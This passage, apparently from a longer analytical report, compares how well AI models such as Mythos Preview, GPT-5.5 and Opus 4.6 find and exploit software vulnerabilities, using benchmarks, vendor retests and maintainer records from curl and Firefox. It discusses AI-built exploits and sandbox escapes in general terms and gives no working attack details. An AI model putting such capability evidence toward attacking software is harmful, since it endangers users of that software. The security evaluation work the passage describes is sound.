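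Carlini and colleagues give a nearly full count for one set of exploits. They gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those succeeded. One of the exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The success rate would be lower on all 100 flaws, because the model chose its own targets, and in a few cases it referred to published instructions for exploiting the flaw. But a success rate above 50% on 40 targets is too high to attribute to rare luck. Selective publication can't explain this result or the 7,000 entry points, though it can explain why the public heard about the most impressive flaws.

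### Outside tests of two different versions

One outside test, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reports a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step cyber range that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site.

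Within weeks, GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview's results. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, which AISI later revised to 3 of 10. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI found that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. The gaps between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on the two tests are too small to be good evidence that either model was better.

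Axios noted that Anthropic had expected other companies to take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. Judging by AISI's first results, the lead lasted a few weeks.

But those results came from a pre-release version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Glasswing's partners received. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. It also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions would differ by at least as much as these two did on The Last Ones about 37% of the time. Better evidence of a real difference comes from Epoch AI, which combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found the early version very close to GPT-5.5 and the April version much stronger.

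Many people who argued about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 were therefore discussing different models with the same name. The outside hacking tests described in the system card also used an early snapshot, so anyone who relied on those tests alone would have underestimated the model the partners received.

XBOW found Mythos Preview substantially better than earlier models at spotting possible vulnerabilities, especially when it could read the source code. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was larger when both models worked from the code alone than when they could probe a live website. Since XBOW sold GPT-5.5 as part of its product, it had little reason to exaggerate Anthropic's lead.

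### The jump against earlier trends

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster of AISI's two trend estimates, a doubling time of 4.7 months. Leaving out any single earlier model changed that estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI made the estimate in February 2026, before it tested either model, so it could not have chosen the trend line to make the new models look exceptional.

AISI can't say how far above the line they were. Only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so the tasks were too easy to show where the model's reliability begins to fall. AISI also has few human completion times for most of those long tasks.

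Two companies' models beat the trend at nearly the same time. This could mean progress had sped up across the whole field, in which case a forecast based on the old rate was wrong for every developer's models. AISI considered it too early to tell.

Epoch AI estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and a test of smart contracts, which are programs that control cryptocurrency. Most of these measure attacks or exploits, so the 7-month lead is weak evidence of how well the model finds flaws.

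On the smart contracts, the jump looks less like a break from the earlier trend. Cheng and colleagues had models attack copies of 12 contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview could have taken $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. They estimate that the amount Anthropic's models could take had been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, so a 75% lead is less than one doubling. With only 12 contracts, a single valuable one can change the total a lot, but this measure was already rising very fast before Mythos Preview.

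### Finding flaws and building exploits

The results look quite different when sorted by skill. All the rows compare Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview.

| Test | What it counts | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced from a description | 67% | 83% |
| 7,000 entry points | Crashes at levels 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| 7,000 entry points | Full control of the program | 0 | 10 |
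| Firefox | Working exploits | 2 in about 350 attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| ExploitGym | Exploits using the intended flaw, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench | Flaws used to run code, out of 41 | 0 | 18 |

The tests in the top two rows come closest to measuring how well a model finds flaws. Mythos Preview scored a quarter higher than Opus 4.6 on one and slightly more than twice as high on the other. Opus 4.6 was already good at this work, and Anthropic had used Claude to find more than 500 zero-days in open-source software before it announced Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data.

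The evidence for gradual progress at finding flaws is weaker than the evidence for abrupt progress at exploiting them. CyberGym had little room left to show a large gain. Epoch AI, which later used a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, suspects the benchmark is essentially saturated. Epoch knew of no public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. XBOW's result suggests that such a benchmark might show a larger lead. Counts of newly reported flaws can't show whether progress was gradual, because Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, which greatly increased the amount of searching.

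The sharp rise in exploits may partly reflect the fact that a browser exploit is a chain of steps, and one failed step can break the chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exploit takes ten steps and a model has the same chance of completing each one. If that chance is 60%, the whole exploit works 0.6% of the time (0.6^10), and if it is 97%, the exploit works 74% of the time (0.97^10). Those two results are close to the Firefox success rates of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry them, but the example shows how a model can be fairly good at every step and still rarely complete the whole task.

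A test that gives credit for separate steps might therefore warn of a jump earlier than a pass-or-fail test. Using ExploitBench, which gives credit for 16 steps, Cheng and colleagues found that all the models they tested could reach or trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress towards controlling memory inside V8's own sandbox. Mythos Preview was the only one that could reliably escape that sandbox. Opus 4.6 had already made some progress towards full exploits, but ExploitBench came out only after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

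Anthropic regularly tested its models on its five-level scale for crashes. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 once and went no higher. Those results gave almost no sign that the next model would take full control of ten programs.

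## Older and smaller models tested on the Mythos bugs

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISLE, a competitor that sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, replied that cheap models already on the market could recognise the flaws in Anthropic's best-known examples. Fort, who founded AISLE, reports its tests in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* and argues that the advantage comes more from the system around a model than from the model itself, a conclusion that suits the company. If Fort is right, released models could already find these flaws and lacked only the right system around them, which would make this an elicitation gap.

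### Five separate jobs

Fort divides the work into five stages. Scanning means searching a large codebase for functions worth examining. Detection means finding what is wrong with a given piece of code. Triage separates real flaws from false alarms and judges how serious they are. Patching repairs the flaw, and exploit building turns it into a working attack. Fort thinks Anthropic's announcement blended these stages, which gave the impression that they all require the most advanced model.

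In Fort's account, a good system does the scanning and hands small pieces of code to a cheap model. That model will miss more per file than a strong one would, but it is cheap enough to run on every file. Fort accepts that building exploits may depend more on the strongest models, but argues that defenders need exploits less often.

### What the small models recognised

AISLE's first tests mostly measured detection. One used a buffer overflow in FreeBSD's network file sharing that Mythos Preview had found and exploited. Fort gave eight models the vulnerable function, about 60 lines long, and explained that it handles data arriving from the network. Each model answered in a single call, without tools. All eight found the overflow, including GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model from OpenAI that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

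The other test used the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which depends on a number growing too large and wrapping around. The prompt included a hint to consider wraparound, but only one of eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, recovered the full explanation, and Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, concluded that the OpenBSD code was robust.

Fort reads these uneven results as evidence that no model is best at everything, and adds a third test in which some small models did better than much larger ones. The models had to recognise that a short program was safe even though it looked vulnerable. But the test used a single snippet from a well-known exercise, and AISLE had first run it in May 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic compared with Mythos Preview, answered correctly.

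AISLE neither built nor ran an exploit. Fort told the models which of FreeBSD's defences were missing and asked how an attacker might use the overflow. Their outlines were plausible, but none included Mythos Preview's solution to the main practical obstacle. Several contained other solutions, which Fort did not try. These untested outlines are weak evidence of skill at exploitation.

Fort says that a model's performance when given the right function is an upper bound on how well it would do searching the whole codebase. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of the tests, compared testing a model this way to asking it to tell a needle from a single straw.

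### The same function after the repair

Two days later, Fort added a test that another researcher had suggested. Fort ran six of the models three times each on the vulnerable FreeBSD function and three times each on the repaired version. All 18 answers about the vulnerable version were correct, but 12 of the 18 about the repaired version still reported the flaw.

GPT-OSS-120b was right about the repaired code every time, Qwen3 32B twice and Codestral once. The other three models reported a vulnerability in every run on both the original and the repaired code. Their answers therefore did not distinguish vulnerable code from repaired code, and they would have done equally well in the first test by calling every function of this kind dangerous.

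This matters a great deal in a real search, because nearly all the code is safe. Suppose a scanner checks 10,000 functions, ten of them contain real flaws, and it finds all ten. If it also wrongly flags two thirds of the other 9,990, it raises 6,660 false alarms:

10 / (10 + 6,660) ≈ 0.15%

About one alert in 667 is real. At ten minutes per alert (again an invented figure), checking them all would take about 1,100 hours, or more than six months of full-time work.

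The false-alarm rate for ordinary code is probably lower than two thirds. The repaired function still looks much like a textbook error, and the prompt may have encouraged the models to find something. Eighteen answers about one function are also a poor basis for an estimate. But even a rate of 5% would produce about 500 false alarms for the ten real flaws.

Taking a majority vote across runs of the same model would not have solved the problem, because four of the six models were wrong in at least two of their three runs. Fort concluded, reasonably, that the system around the model has to catch these errors, but these first tests did not include such a system.

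### The right file, without hints

Ten days after Fort's first post, Semgrep published an experiment that appeared to show the opposite. It put five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in an agent harness and pointed them at the files containing the two flaws. The prompt asked them to find the vulnerability but gave no hint about its type. Each model had eight runs per file, and no model found either flaw by Semgrep's standard.

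Under the strict scoring standard, a model earned full marks only if it put the right function first in its report and gave specific details of the flaw. In the FreeBSD file, 10 of the 40 runs named the right function somewhere in the report. Opus 4.6 named it in seven of its eight runs, but always after a wrong finding. In the OpenBSD file, 11 of 40 runs named the right function, and eight of those were from the open model Qwen 3.6-plus. These reports would have given a security team a useful lead, though the team would also have had to check the wrong findings.

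When Semgrep supplied only the FreeBSD function, the models from all three big American companies listed the bug first in every run. None gave the details needed for full marks, but AISLE might well have counted many of those answers as successes, so part of the disagreement comes from how the two companies graded answers.

The harness explains more of the difference in results. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested two of the same models in the coding agent OpenCode. Each model first planned how to divide the file, and a separate agent then examined each piece, with access to the rest of the code. Opus 4.6 found both the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws in all three runs. GPT-5.4 also found the FreeBSD flaw in every run but never found the OpenBSD one.

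Given the whole OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 had failed all eight of Semgrep's runs and never named the right function. If the two set-ups were equally good, a split of 0 out of 8 and 3 out of 3 would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that Opus 4.6 could detect even the subtler flaw and that the simpler set-up failed to reveal this ability.

Vidoc had also chosen the files from Anthropic's published examples. The plan divided the FreeBSD file into 42 pieces, one of which held the flaw, and Vidoc does not report how many false alarms came from the other 41. Both models had only partial success on two other Mythos examples, in the video library FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL.

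Both companies' conclusions suit their products. Semgrep, which sells code scanning, found that narrowing the search beforehand helped the models. Vidoc, which sells a system for managing and checking what models report, presents that work as the hard part.

### AISLE's scanner

A week after its first tests, AISLE released a scanner that works on whole files. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes it as deliberately simple. A cheap model writes a short security briefing on each file, and a second call looks for flaws. Each suspected flaw then goes through several rounds of review aimed at rejecting it. The models can search the code for text but cannot run anything. The prompts contain worked examples of common memory errors in C.

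Fort ran six models, three times each, on the 1,653-line file with the FreeBSD flaw. They found it in 13 of 18 runs and correctly reported no such flaw in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file. Three of these models had also taken the earlier test, so their results show what the scanner changed:

| Three models in both tests | Isolated function | Whole file in the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Found the real flaw | 9 of 9 runs | 6 of 9 runs |
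| Did not report it after the repair | 5 of 9 runs | 8 of 9 runs |

The scanner made the models more cautious, which led to some missed detections. It also had a harder task because it received the whole file. But a run on the repaired file counted as correct if it did not report this particular flaw, even if it raised other false alarms, so the 17 out of 18 is not a false-alarm rate.

Fort then had GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, scan about 35,000 files of FreeBSD kernel code. Hundreds of findings remained after automatic review, and AISLE checked the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest. Some were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same part of the system as the Mythos flaw, and the project's security team was investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years. All of that weekend's work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100.

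This search had no answer known in advance, so it is better evidence for Fort's argument than the tests on isolated functions. It does not show that the scan would have led AISLE to the Mythos flaw, since Fort tested that flaw only in its own file. People checked only the findings that ranked in the top 30 or 40. Fort does not report how many of these were false, or claim that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw.

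*System Over Model, Tested*, by the security trainer clearbluejar, describes a test of the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, again including the vulnerable one. In the first run with each of two small open models, the FreeBSD flaw was missing from the final list. Google's Gemma had described a safety check that wasn't in the code, while GPT-OSS-20b had found the flaw but lost it in the review stage. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 reruns on the vulnerable file. GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived 11 of 14 repeats of the review.

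The false alarms were more persistent. Gemma's first run produced 30 findings that the scanner marked as valid. clearbluejar checked them all and found only one real bug, which was unrelated to the Mythos flaw. An extra stage, in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw, cut the 30 findings to 5. In a separate check, that stage kept the Mythos flaw in all five runs. clearbluejar sells a course on building such systems, but published the code and the failed runs.

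### A benchmark of AISLE's own discoveries

AISLE has since tested small models on many more flaws. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) used 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's system had found in eight projects. They ran ten small or cheap models four times each in a scanner of the same design. The best model found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities.

With the security briefing, the median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C, the language of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels. Eleven flaws, nine of them in C, were not found by any model.

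Running the same model repeatedly helped less than it would have if the runs were independent. A single run found on average 68% of the flaws that four runs found together. Combining different models worked better than repeating one. Twelve runs divided among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four runs of the best single model found 65 for $128.

Simecek and colleagues, all of whom worked for or with AISLE, acknowledge that they used the known answers to choose the files for each task. They call this a "substantial localization oracle", meaning that much of the search was already done. They also report only three or four findings for each real flaw rediscovered. That ratio would be worse in an ordinary search, because every task in the benchmark contains at least one real flaw. AISLE's system had originally found all 95 flaws, so the benchmark leaves out any that the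 system could not find.

### AISLE's record in OpenSSL

AISLE has also discovered new flaws, for which it did not know the answer beforehand. The January 2026 release of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, fixed 12 vulnerabilities. OpenSSL's own list, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, credits AISLE's researchers with all 12, one of them jointly with someone outside the company. OpenSSL rated one as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*, the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technology officer confirms that AISLE disclosed them all.

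That release came four weeks before Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. So one expert company, using existing models, could already find many unknown flaws in heavily checked code.

AISLE says it found five of the seven flaws in the April release. Anthropic independently reported one of the five on 10 March, 63 days after AISLE reported it on 6 January (OpenSSL, 2026). Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by then, though the advisory doesn't name the model they used.

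In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort credits AISLE with 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL disclosed over three releases. Fort also counts three public findings each for AISLE and Anthropic in FreeBSD, and AISLE has found several flaws in curl. Fort concludes that AISLE matches Mythos Preview at finding zero-days, but doesn't claim that it does so at exploits. The post is openly promotional, as AISLE was offering its system as a replacement for Mythos Preview after a US government directive cut off foreign customers' access.

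These counts are a poor way to compare the two models' abilities. AISLE may have spent far more effort on OpenSSL than Anthropic did, and most of what Anthropic had found was still confidential in April. AISLE has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and does not say which models found which flaws. The small models in its simple scanner can't account for its record, because Fort expected that scanner to miss most of the OpenSSL flaws. Maintainers have confirmed that the credited flaws are real, but AISLE has not published how many attempts or hours of expert work they took, or how many of its reports were rejected.

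### Repeated runs of small models

Another argument for small models is their price. The security researcher known as LiveOverflow compared models for Hacktron, which sells automated code scanning. The test used two flaws that let an attacker bypass the login protection of oauth2-proxy, a widely used program that controls access to websites. Neither flaw was a Mythos example. A colleague had found both with Claude Code, using $200 in tokens and one or two days of work. Every model then received the same prepared information about the code.

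| Model | First flaw | Second flaw | Average findings per run | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 7 runs | 5 of 7 | about 260 | $79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | about 390 | $55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | about 30 | $12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | about 490 | $10 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | about 78 | $2.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | about 264 | $3.70 |

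Hacktron argues that 20 runs of GPT-5.4 nano, with a 10% chance each, would find the first flaw almost 90% of the time and cost less than one run of Opus 4.6. That is correct if the rate is 10%, but the estimate comes from one success in ten runs, which is consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. At the low end, 20 runs would succeed only about 5% of the time.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of checking, since Hacktron counted findings before validating them. Twenty runs of GPT-5.4 nano would cost $56 and produce about 1,560 findings, compared with $79 and 260 findings for one run of Opus 4.6. That saves $23 but leaves about 1,300 more findings to check. If checking each one costs more than about two cents, the single run of Opus 4.6 is cheaper. Removing duplicates would help the small model, but probably not enough if a person has to do the checking.

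Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite supports Hacktron's argument much better, because it found both flaws almost every time while reporting about as many findings as Opus 4.6. Hacktron used similar cheap models throughout development and suspects that its prompts suit this one as a result. If so, a harness tuned to a small model more than made up for the difference in size, at least on this program.

Mythos Preview itself did badly in a later comparison on another kind of web flaw, which lets one user reach another user's data. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos Preview's configuration 15th of 17 by the share of known flaws it found. An open model found a larger share for $4.29 a run. But Mythos Preview ran inside an Anthropic product that looks for many types of flaw at once, and Semgrep graded its answers by a different method. The result may reflect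 that product as much as the model.

### What a retest has to hold fixed

A retest can show that an older model could have made a discovery only if it starts from the same point as the original search. Anthropic's runs started from a whole project, and the model itself ranked the files. The vulnerable FreeBSD function takes up about 60 of the 7.5 million lines that AISLE later scanned. A tester who picks out that function for the model has already ruled out roughly 125,000 other pieces of code of the same size.

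Fort answers part of this objection well. A scanner that reads every file will reach the vulnerable one, so nobody has to know in advance where it is. But the scanner will also raise false alarms in thousands of other files, and somebody has to pick out the real flaw. A fair retest would therefore set a limit on checking in advance and count a flaw as found only if it was identified within that limit.

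Knowing about a flaw in advance can also influence the prompt, as it did with the hint about the OpenBSD flaw, and the number of attempts. clearbluejar reran the vulnerable file because the flaw was known to be there. In a blind search, the natural choice would have been to rerun all 50 files, which would have added more false alarms each time.

A model may even have read about the flaw, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues preferred to test Mythos Preview on zero-days. This is a minor problem for models released before the flaw became public, but it grows with each new model.

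Retesting older models on flaws that Mythos Preview found is biased against them, because the list leaves out flaws that Mythos Preview missed. Such a test can at best show that another model equals Mythos Preview. HoF-Bench has the opposite bias, towards flaws that suit AISLE's methods. Running Mythos Preview and the other model on fresh code and combining their confirmed findings would avoid both problems.

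AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc also did not run Mythos Preview in the harnesses they used for these two flaws. Semgrep's results therefore can't show how large Mythos Preview's lead was. Eight failures by Opus 4.6 are consistent with a success rate of up to 31%. Vidoc's results show that Opus 4.6 performs better with an improved harness, but Mythos Preview might too.

For detection, the evidence favours the elicitation explanation. Several older models could recognise the FreeBSD flaw, and Opus 4.6 could recognise the OpenBSD flaw once a harness divided up the file. These tests don't support extending that explanation to exploits. Fort concedes that Mythos Preview may be ahead there, and Semgrep's *Mythos* identifies exploits as the area of its biggest jump.

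It is still unknown whether an older model would have found the OpenBSD flaw in a blind search, but a test would be affordable. Vidoc paid less than $30 per file, so searching a thousand OpenBSD files with Opus 4.6 would cost less than $30,000, comparable to what Anthropic spent on its own search.

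## How many findings hold up: curl, Firefox and the public record

AISLE's tally of OpenSSL vulnerabilities counts only successes, as do most announcements of flaws found with AI. Such a list can be accurate and still mislead readers about the tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's scanner produces 2,000 reports and 2% of them are real. Staff spend ten minutes checking each report, or about 330 hours in all. They discard 1,960 and send the other 40 to the maintainers, who confirm them all. Outsiders see 40 confirmed vulnerabilities and no false alarms, just as they would if the scanner had produced no false reports.

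Selection also happens between teams. If 50 teams try a new model on real software and five find something remarkable, the public hears from those five. Each flaw they find may get a CVE record, an entry in the public list of known vulnerabilities, but nobody records the other 45 attempts.

Testing the selective-reporting explanation requires evidence from people who receive everything a tool reports, or records that include the failures. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, has published a lot of such evidence.

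### Slop and real bugs at curl in 2025

curl transfers data over networks and has more than 20 billion installations. The project used to pay for valid vulnerability reports, which gave people a reason to send in whatever a chatbot produced. In July 2025, Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, put "AI slop" at about 20% of that year's submissions. Only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities.

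The 5% figure reflects people's own mistakes too, so it does not measure AI's precision. At about two submissions a week, it is also only about three genuine reports by early July. Stenberg suspected that AI had a part in many of the other bad reports but could not tell which.

That autumn curl's maintainers worked through a complete list of 809 possible issues that two companies, ZeroPath and AISLE, had reported after scanning the code with AI tools. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 17 October 2025, about 15% were real problems, which the project fixed. Roughly 120 fixes is an impressive number for a carefully maintained program, and a company could have truthfully advertised it without mentioning that more than five out of six reports led to no fix.

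The curl project received good and bad AI reports at the same time. Stenberg wrote in an email on 13 December 2025 that the project had received six reports in one week that month. Two were plainly slop and one was a real vulnerability. At that point curl had three vulnerabilities waiting for publication, all of which people had found with AI tools.

### A better class of report in 2026

The curl project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. It tried taking them through GitHub, then returned to HackerOne in March. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem from then on. Almost every report now involved AI to some degree, and most were very good.

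Better models are one explanation. Another is that ending payments drove away people who had been sending junk for money. At curl, the two changes came too close together to separate their effects. But in an informal poll by Stenberg, developers from more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel, Python and Wireshark, reported the same trend. Those projects are unlikely to have all changed their payment rules that spring.

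A report could be good without describing a vulnerability. In one April week, seven reports came in and one held up, according to Stenberg's email of 11 April 2026. Others pointed to unclear documentation or described what Stenberg calls "just bugs", where the code is wrong but the team sees no real security risk.

By late May, curl was also receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, according to Stenberg, quoted in Willison (2026). The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so they could rest. At curl, the people who received the reports did much of the sorting that the company's staff did in the invented example.

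### The Mythos scan of curl

Anthropic offered open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg accepted, but the access never came through, so someone else ran the scan and sent him the report. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) says the scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one and rated it low severity. Three others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and the last was just a bug.

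Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that this scan found more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He added that the model might do better on other software. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives. Overall, it mostly identified real defects in the code but was usually wrong about which ones were vulnerabilities.

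One of the five findings was correct, a precision of 20%, but a sample this small is consistent with a true precision anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. The scan provides better evidence about missed flaws, because many people searched curl soon afterwards. The release that followed in June fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity. SecurityWeek reports that this was the most in any curl release and that one flaw was 25 years old.

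AISLE found six of the 18 flaws, another AI company found three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each, according to AISLE's figures in Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*. Stenberg had planned to publish the Mythos flaw in the same release. If it was among the 18, the Mythos scan missed up to 17 others, or fewer if some entered the code after the scan.

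AISLE, which sells its system, presents this as proof that it can outperform the most advanced models. The comparison is uneven. AISLE had been working on curl for about eight months by then, as Fort notes, and the maintainers had already checked hundreds of its reports. Mythos Preview had one scan, run by an outsider. The report's note on methods describes copies of the model reading files and rechecking each suspicion against the source code, but it does not mention running curl. In Anthropic's own searches, the model could run the program and use a debugger. The poor result may therefore reflect an elicitation gap, and a second scan with the same model might have found other flaws.

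Other teams' searches also had low yields. Trail of Bits, a security company, spent a week on curl with OpenAI and reported 22 issues. Stenberg wrote in an email on 12 June 2026 that one of them had been confirmed as a vulnerability so far.

In the autumn, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl's October release would fix 22 more, including the first high-severity one since 2023. By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, whereas it had published 188 in its entire history up to May of that year. If about one report a day arrived outside the July pause, very roughly a quarter of the reports in 2026 were confirmed as vulnerabilities, compared with about 5% in the first half of 2025.

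### One list, two success rates

In November 2026 curl received another complete list, this time from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches open-source projects that sign up. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports how the maintainers judged all 45 claimed vulnerabilities:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Just a bug | 36 | 80% |
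| Not even a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its suggested repair would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 11% described vulnerabilities, while 41, or 91%, identified a real problem. The first figure measures how often the scanner finds vulnerabilities, and the second is more useful for judging how often it wastes a maintainer's time. The curl team had also recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, so a report that counted as a vulnerability in 2025 might now be classed as just a bug. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but thought far too many problems were labeled as vulnerabilities.

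The share of real problems had risen from about 15% in the 2025 scans to 91%. The rise can't be attributed entirely to a better model, because the two figures come from different scanners and Anthropic does not officially say which model the service uses. Many of these findings came with a working demonstration of the problem, and a scanner that must produce one will discard many bad guesses. But the change is too large to be an effect of the stricter bar, which only affects which bugs count as vulnerabilities. Bugs had also become harder to find, because the project had fixed so many of the easier ones between the scans.

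Selective publication can't have produced these figures, because the maintainers judged every item they received and Stenberg posted the reports publicly as separate issues, though Anthropic may have filtered the list before sending it.

### 423 fixes in Firefox

Mozilla fixed between 20 and 30 security bugs in Firefox in a typical month of 2025. It fixed 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks down the April total, but it splits 111 of those bugs only "roughly" into thirds, so three figures in the breakdown are approximate.

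| How the bug was found | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same harness | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview accounts for at least 64% of the fixes, or about 73% if we include the other releases. Mozilla does not sell the model, and its own engineers had to repair each bug, so the bugs were almost certainly real. Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

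Mozilla gives a high rating to certain kinds of memory errors because it assumes a determined attacker might be able to exploit them, and it usually does not build an exploit to check. A high rating therefore does not mean that the bug alone is enough to attack Firefox. In several of the published examples, the attacker must already have taken over the restricted process that displays a web page.

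The 271 also counts only successes. Mozilla doesn't report how many runs it made or how many reports it rejected. It does explain how it kept false alarms down. Earlier trials with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which only read the code, had produced too many to be practical. The new harness lets the model write and run a test for each suspected bug, and it discards any bug the model can't reproduce. Mozilla then built a system for removing duplicates, assigning bugs to engineers and releasing fixes.

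Mozilla credits both the harness and the better models, and its figures don't separate their effects. Using an early version of the harness, Claude Opus 4.6 had already found what Mozilla calls an impressive number of unknown vulnerabilities, but the post doesn't include the number or any run of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same files. Without the bugs credited to Mythos Preview, about 115 remain, still around four times as many as in a busy month of 2025. People were looking harder in general, and a month's fixes can also include flaws from several weeks of searching.

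### Why Firefox produced hundreds and curl produced one

Part of the difference comes from the software. A browser runs code from any website a user visits, and it has to keep many complicated parts, such as page layout, scripting and several processes, consistent with one another. curl has a much narrower job and only 176,000 lines of code. The Mythos report on curl found no memory errors, and it listed protective practices in the code, such as fixed limits on the size of buffers and numbers, that rule out many of the usual ones.

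Three AI tools had already scanned curl before Mythos Preview did, and its developers had fixed the flaws those tools found. AI tools had scanned Firefox too, but Mozilla began building its own harness only after Anthropic sent it a first set of bugs in February. A new tool will find less in code that similar tools have just searched, so curl is the better test of what Mythos Preview adds to earlier tools. Firefox is a better test of how much a well-organised search can find.

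The searches differed too. Mozilla ran many copies of the model in parallel, each on one file, inside a harness that its engineers kept improving as bug reports came in. curl got a single report from a scan that apparently only read the code.

Finally, the two projects count security bugs differently. Mozilla classifies them by their symptoms, while curl's team asks whether an attacker could realistically gain anything. The curl team might have treated some of Mozilla's 11 low-severity bugs, such as safe crashes, as ordinary bugs, but that could explain only a small part of the gap between 271 and one.

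### A survey with denominators

Two projects can't establish how often AI findings hold up elsewhere. For a broader survey, Lbath and colleagues, some of whom work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collected about 53,000 sources, including academic papers, company posts and maintainers' accounts. AI agents read in full the 1,100 most likely to affect the results and supported each value they recorded with a quotation, which a script checked against the source. Two of the researchers reviewed the 128 dated results in the final map. They agreed with the agents on the level of autonomy for 90% of the steps they kept. In an earlier round, before they had written down their scoring rules, they had agreed on only 10 of 16.

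The autonomy scale borrows its structure from the levels of self-driving cars and depends on what work is left for a person:

| Level | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
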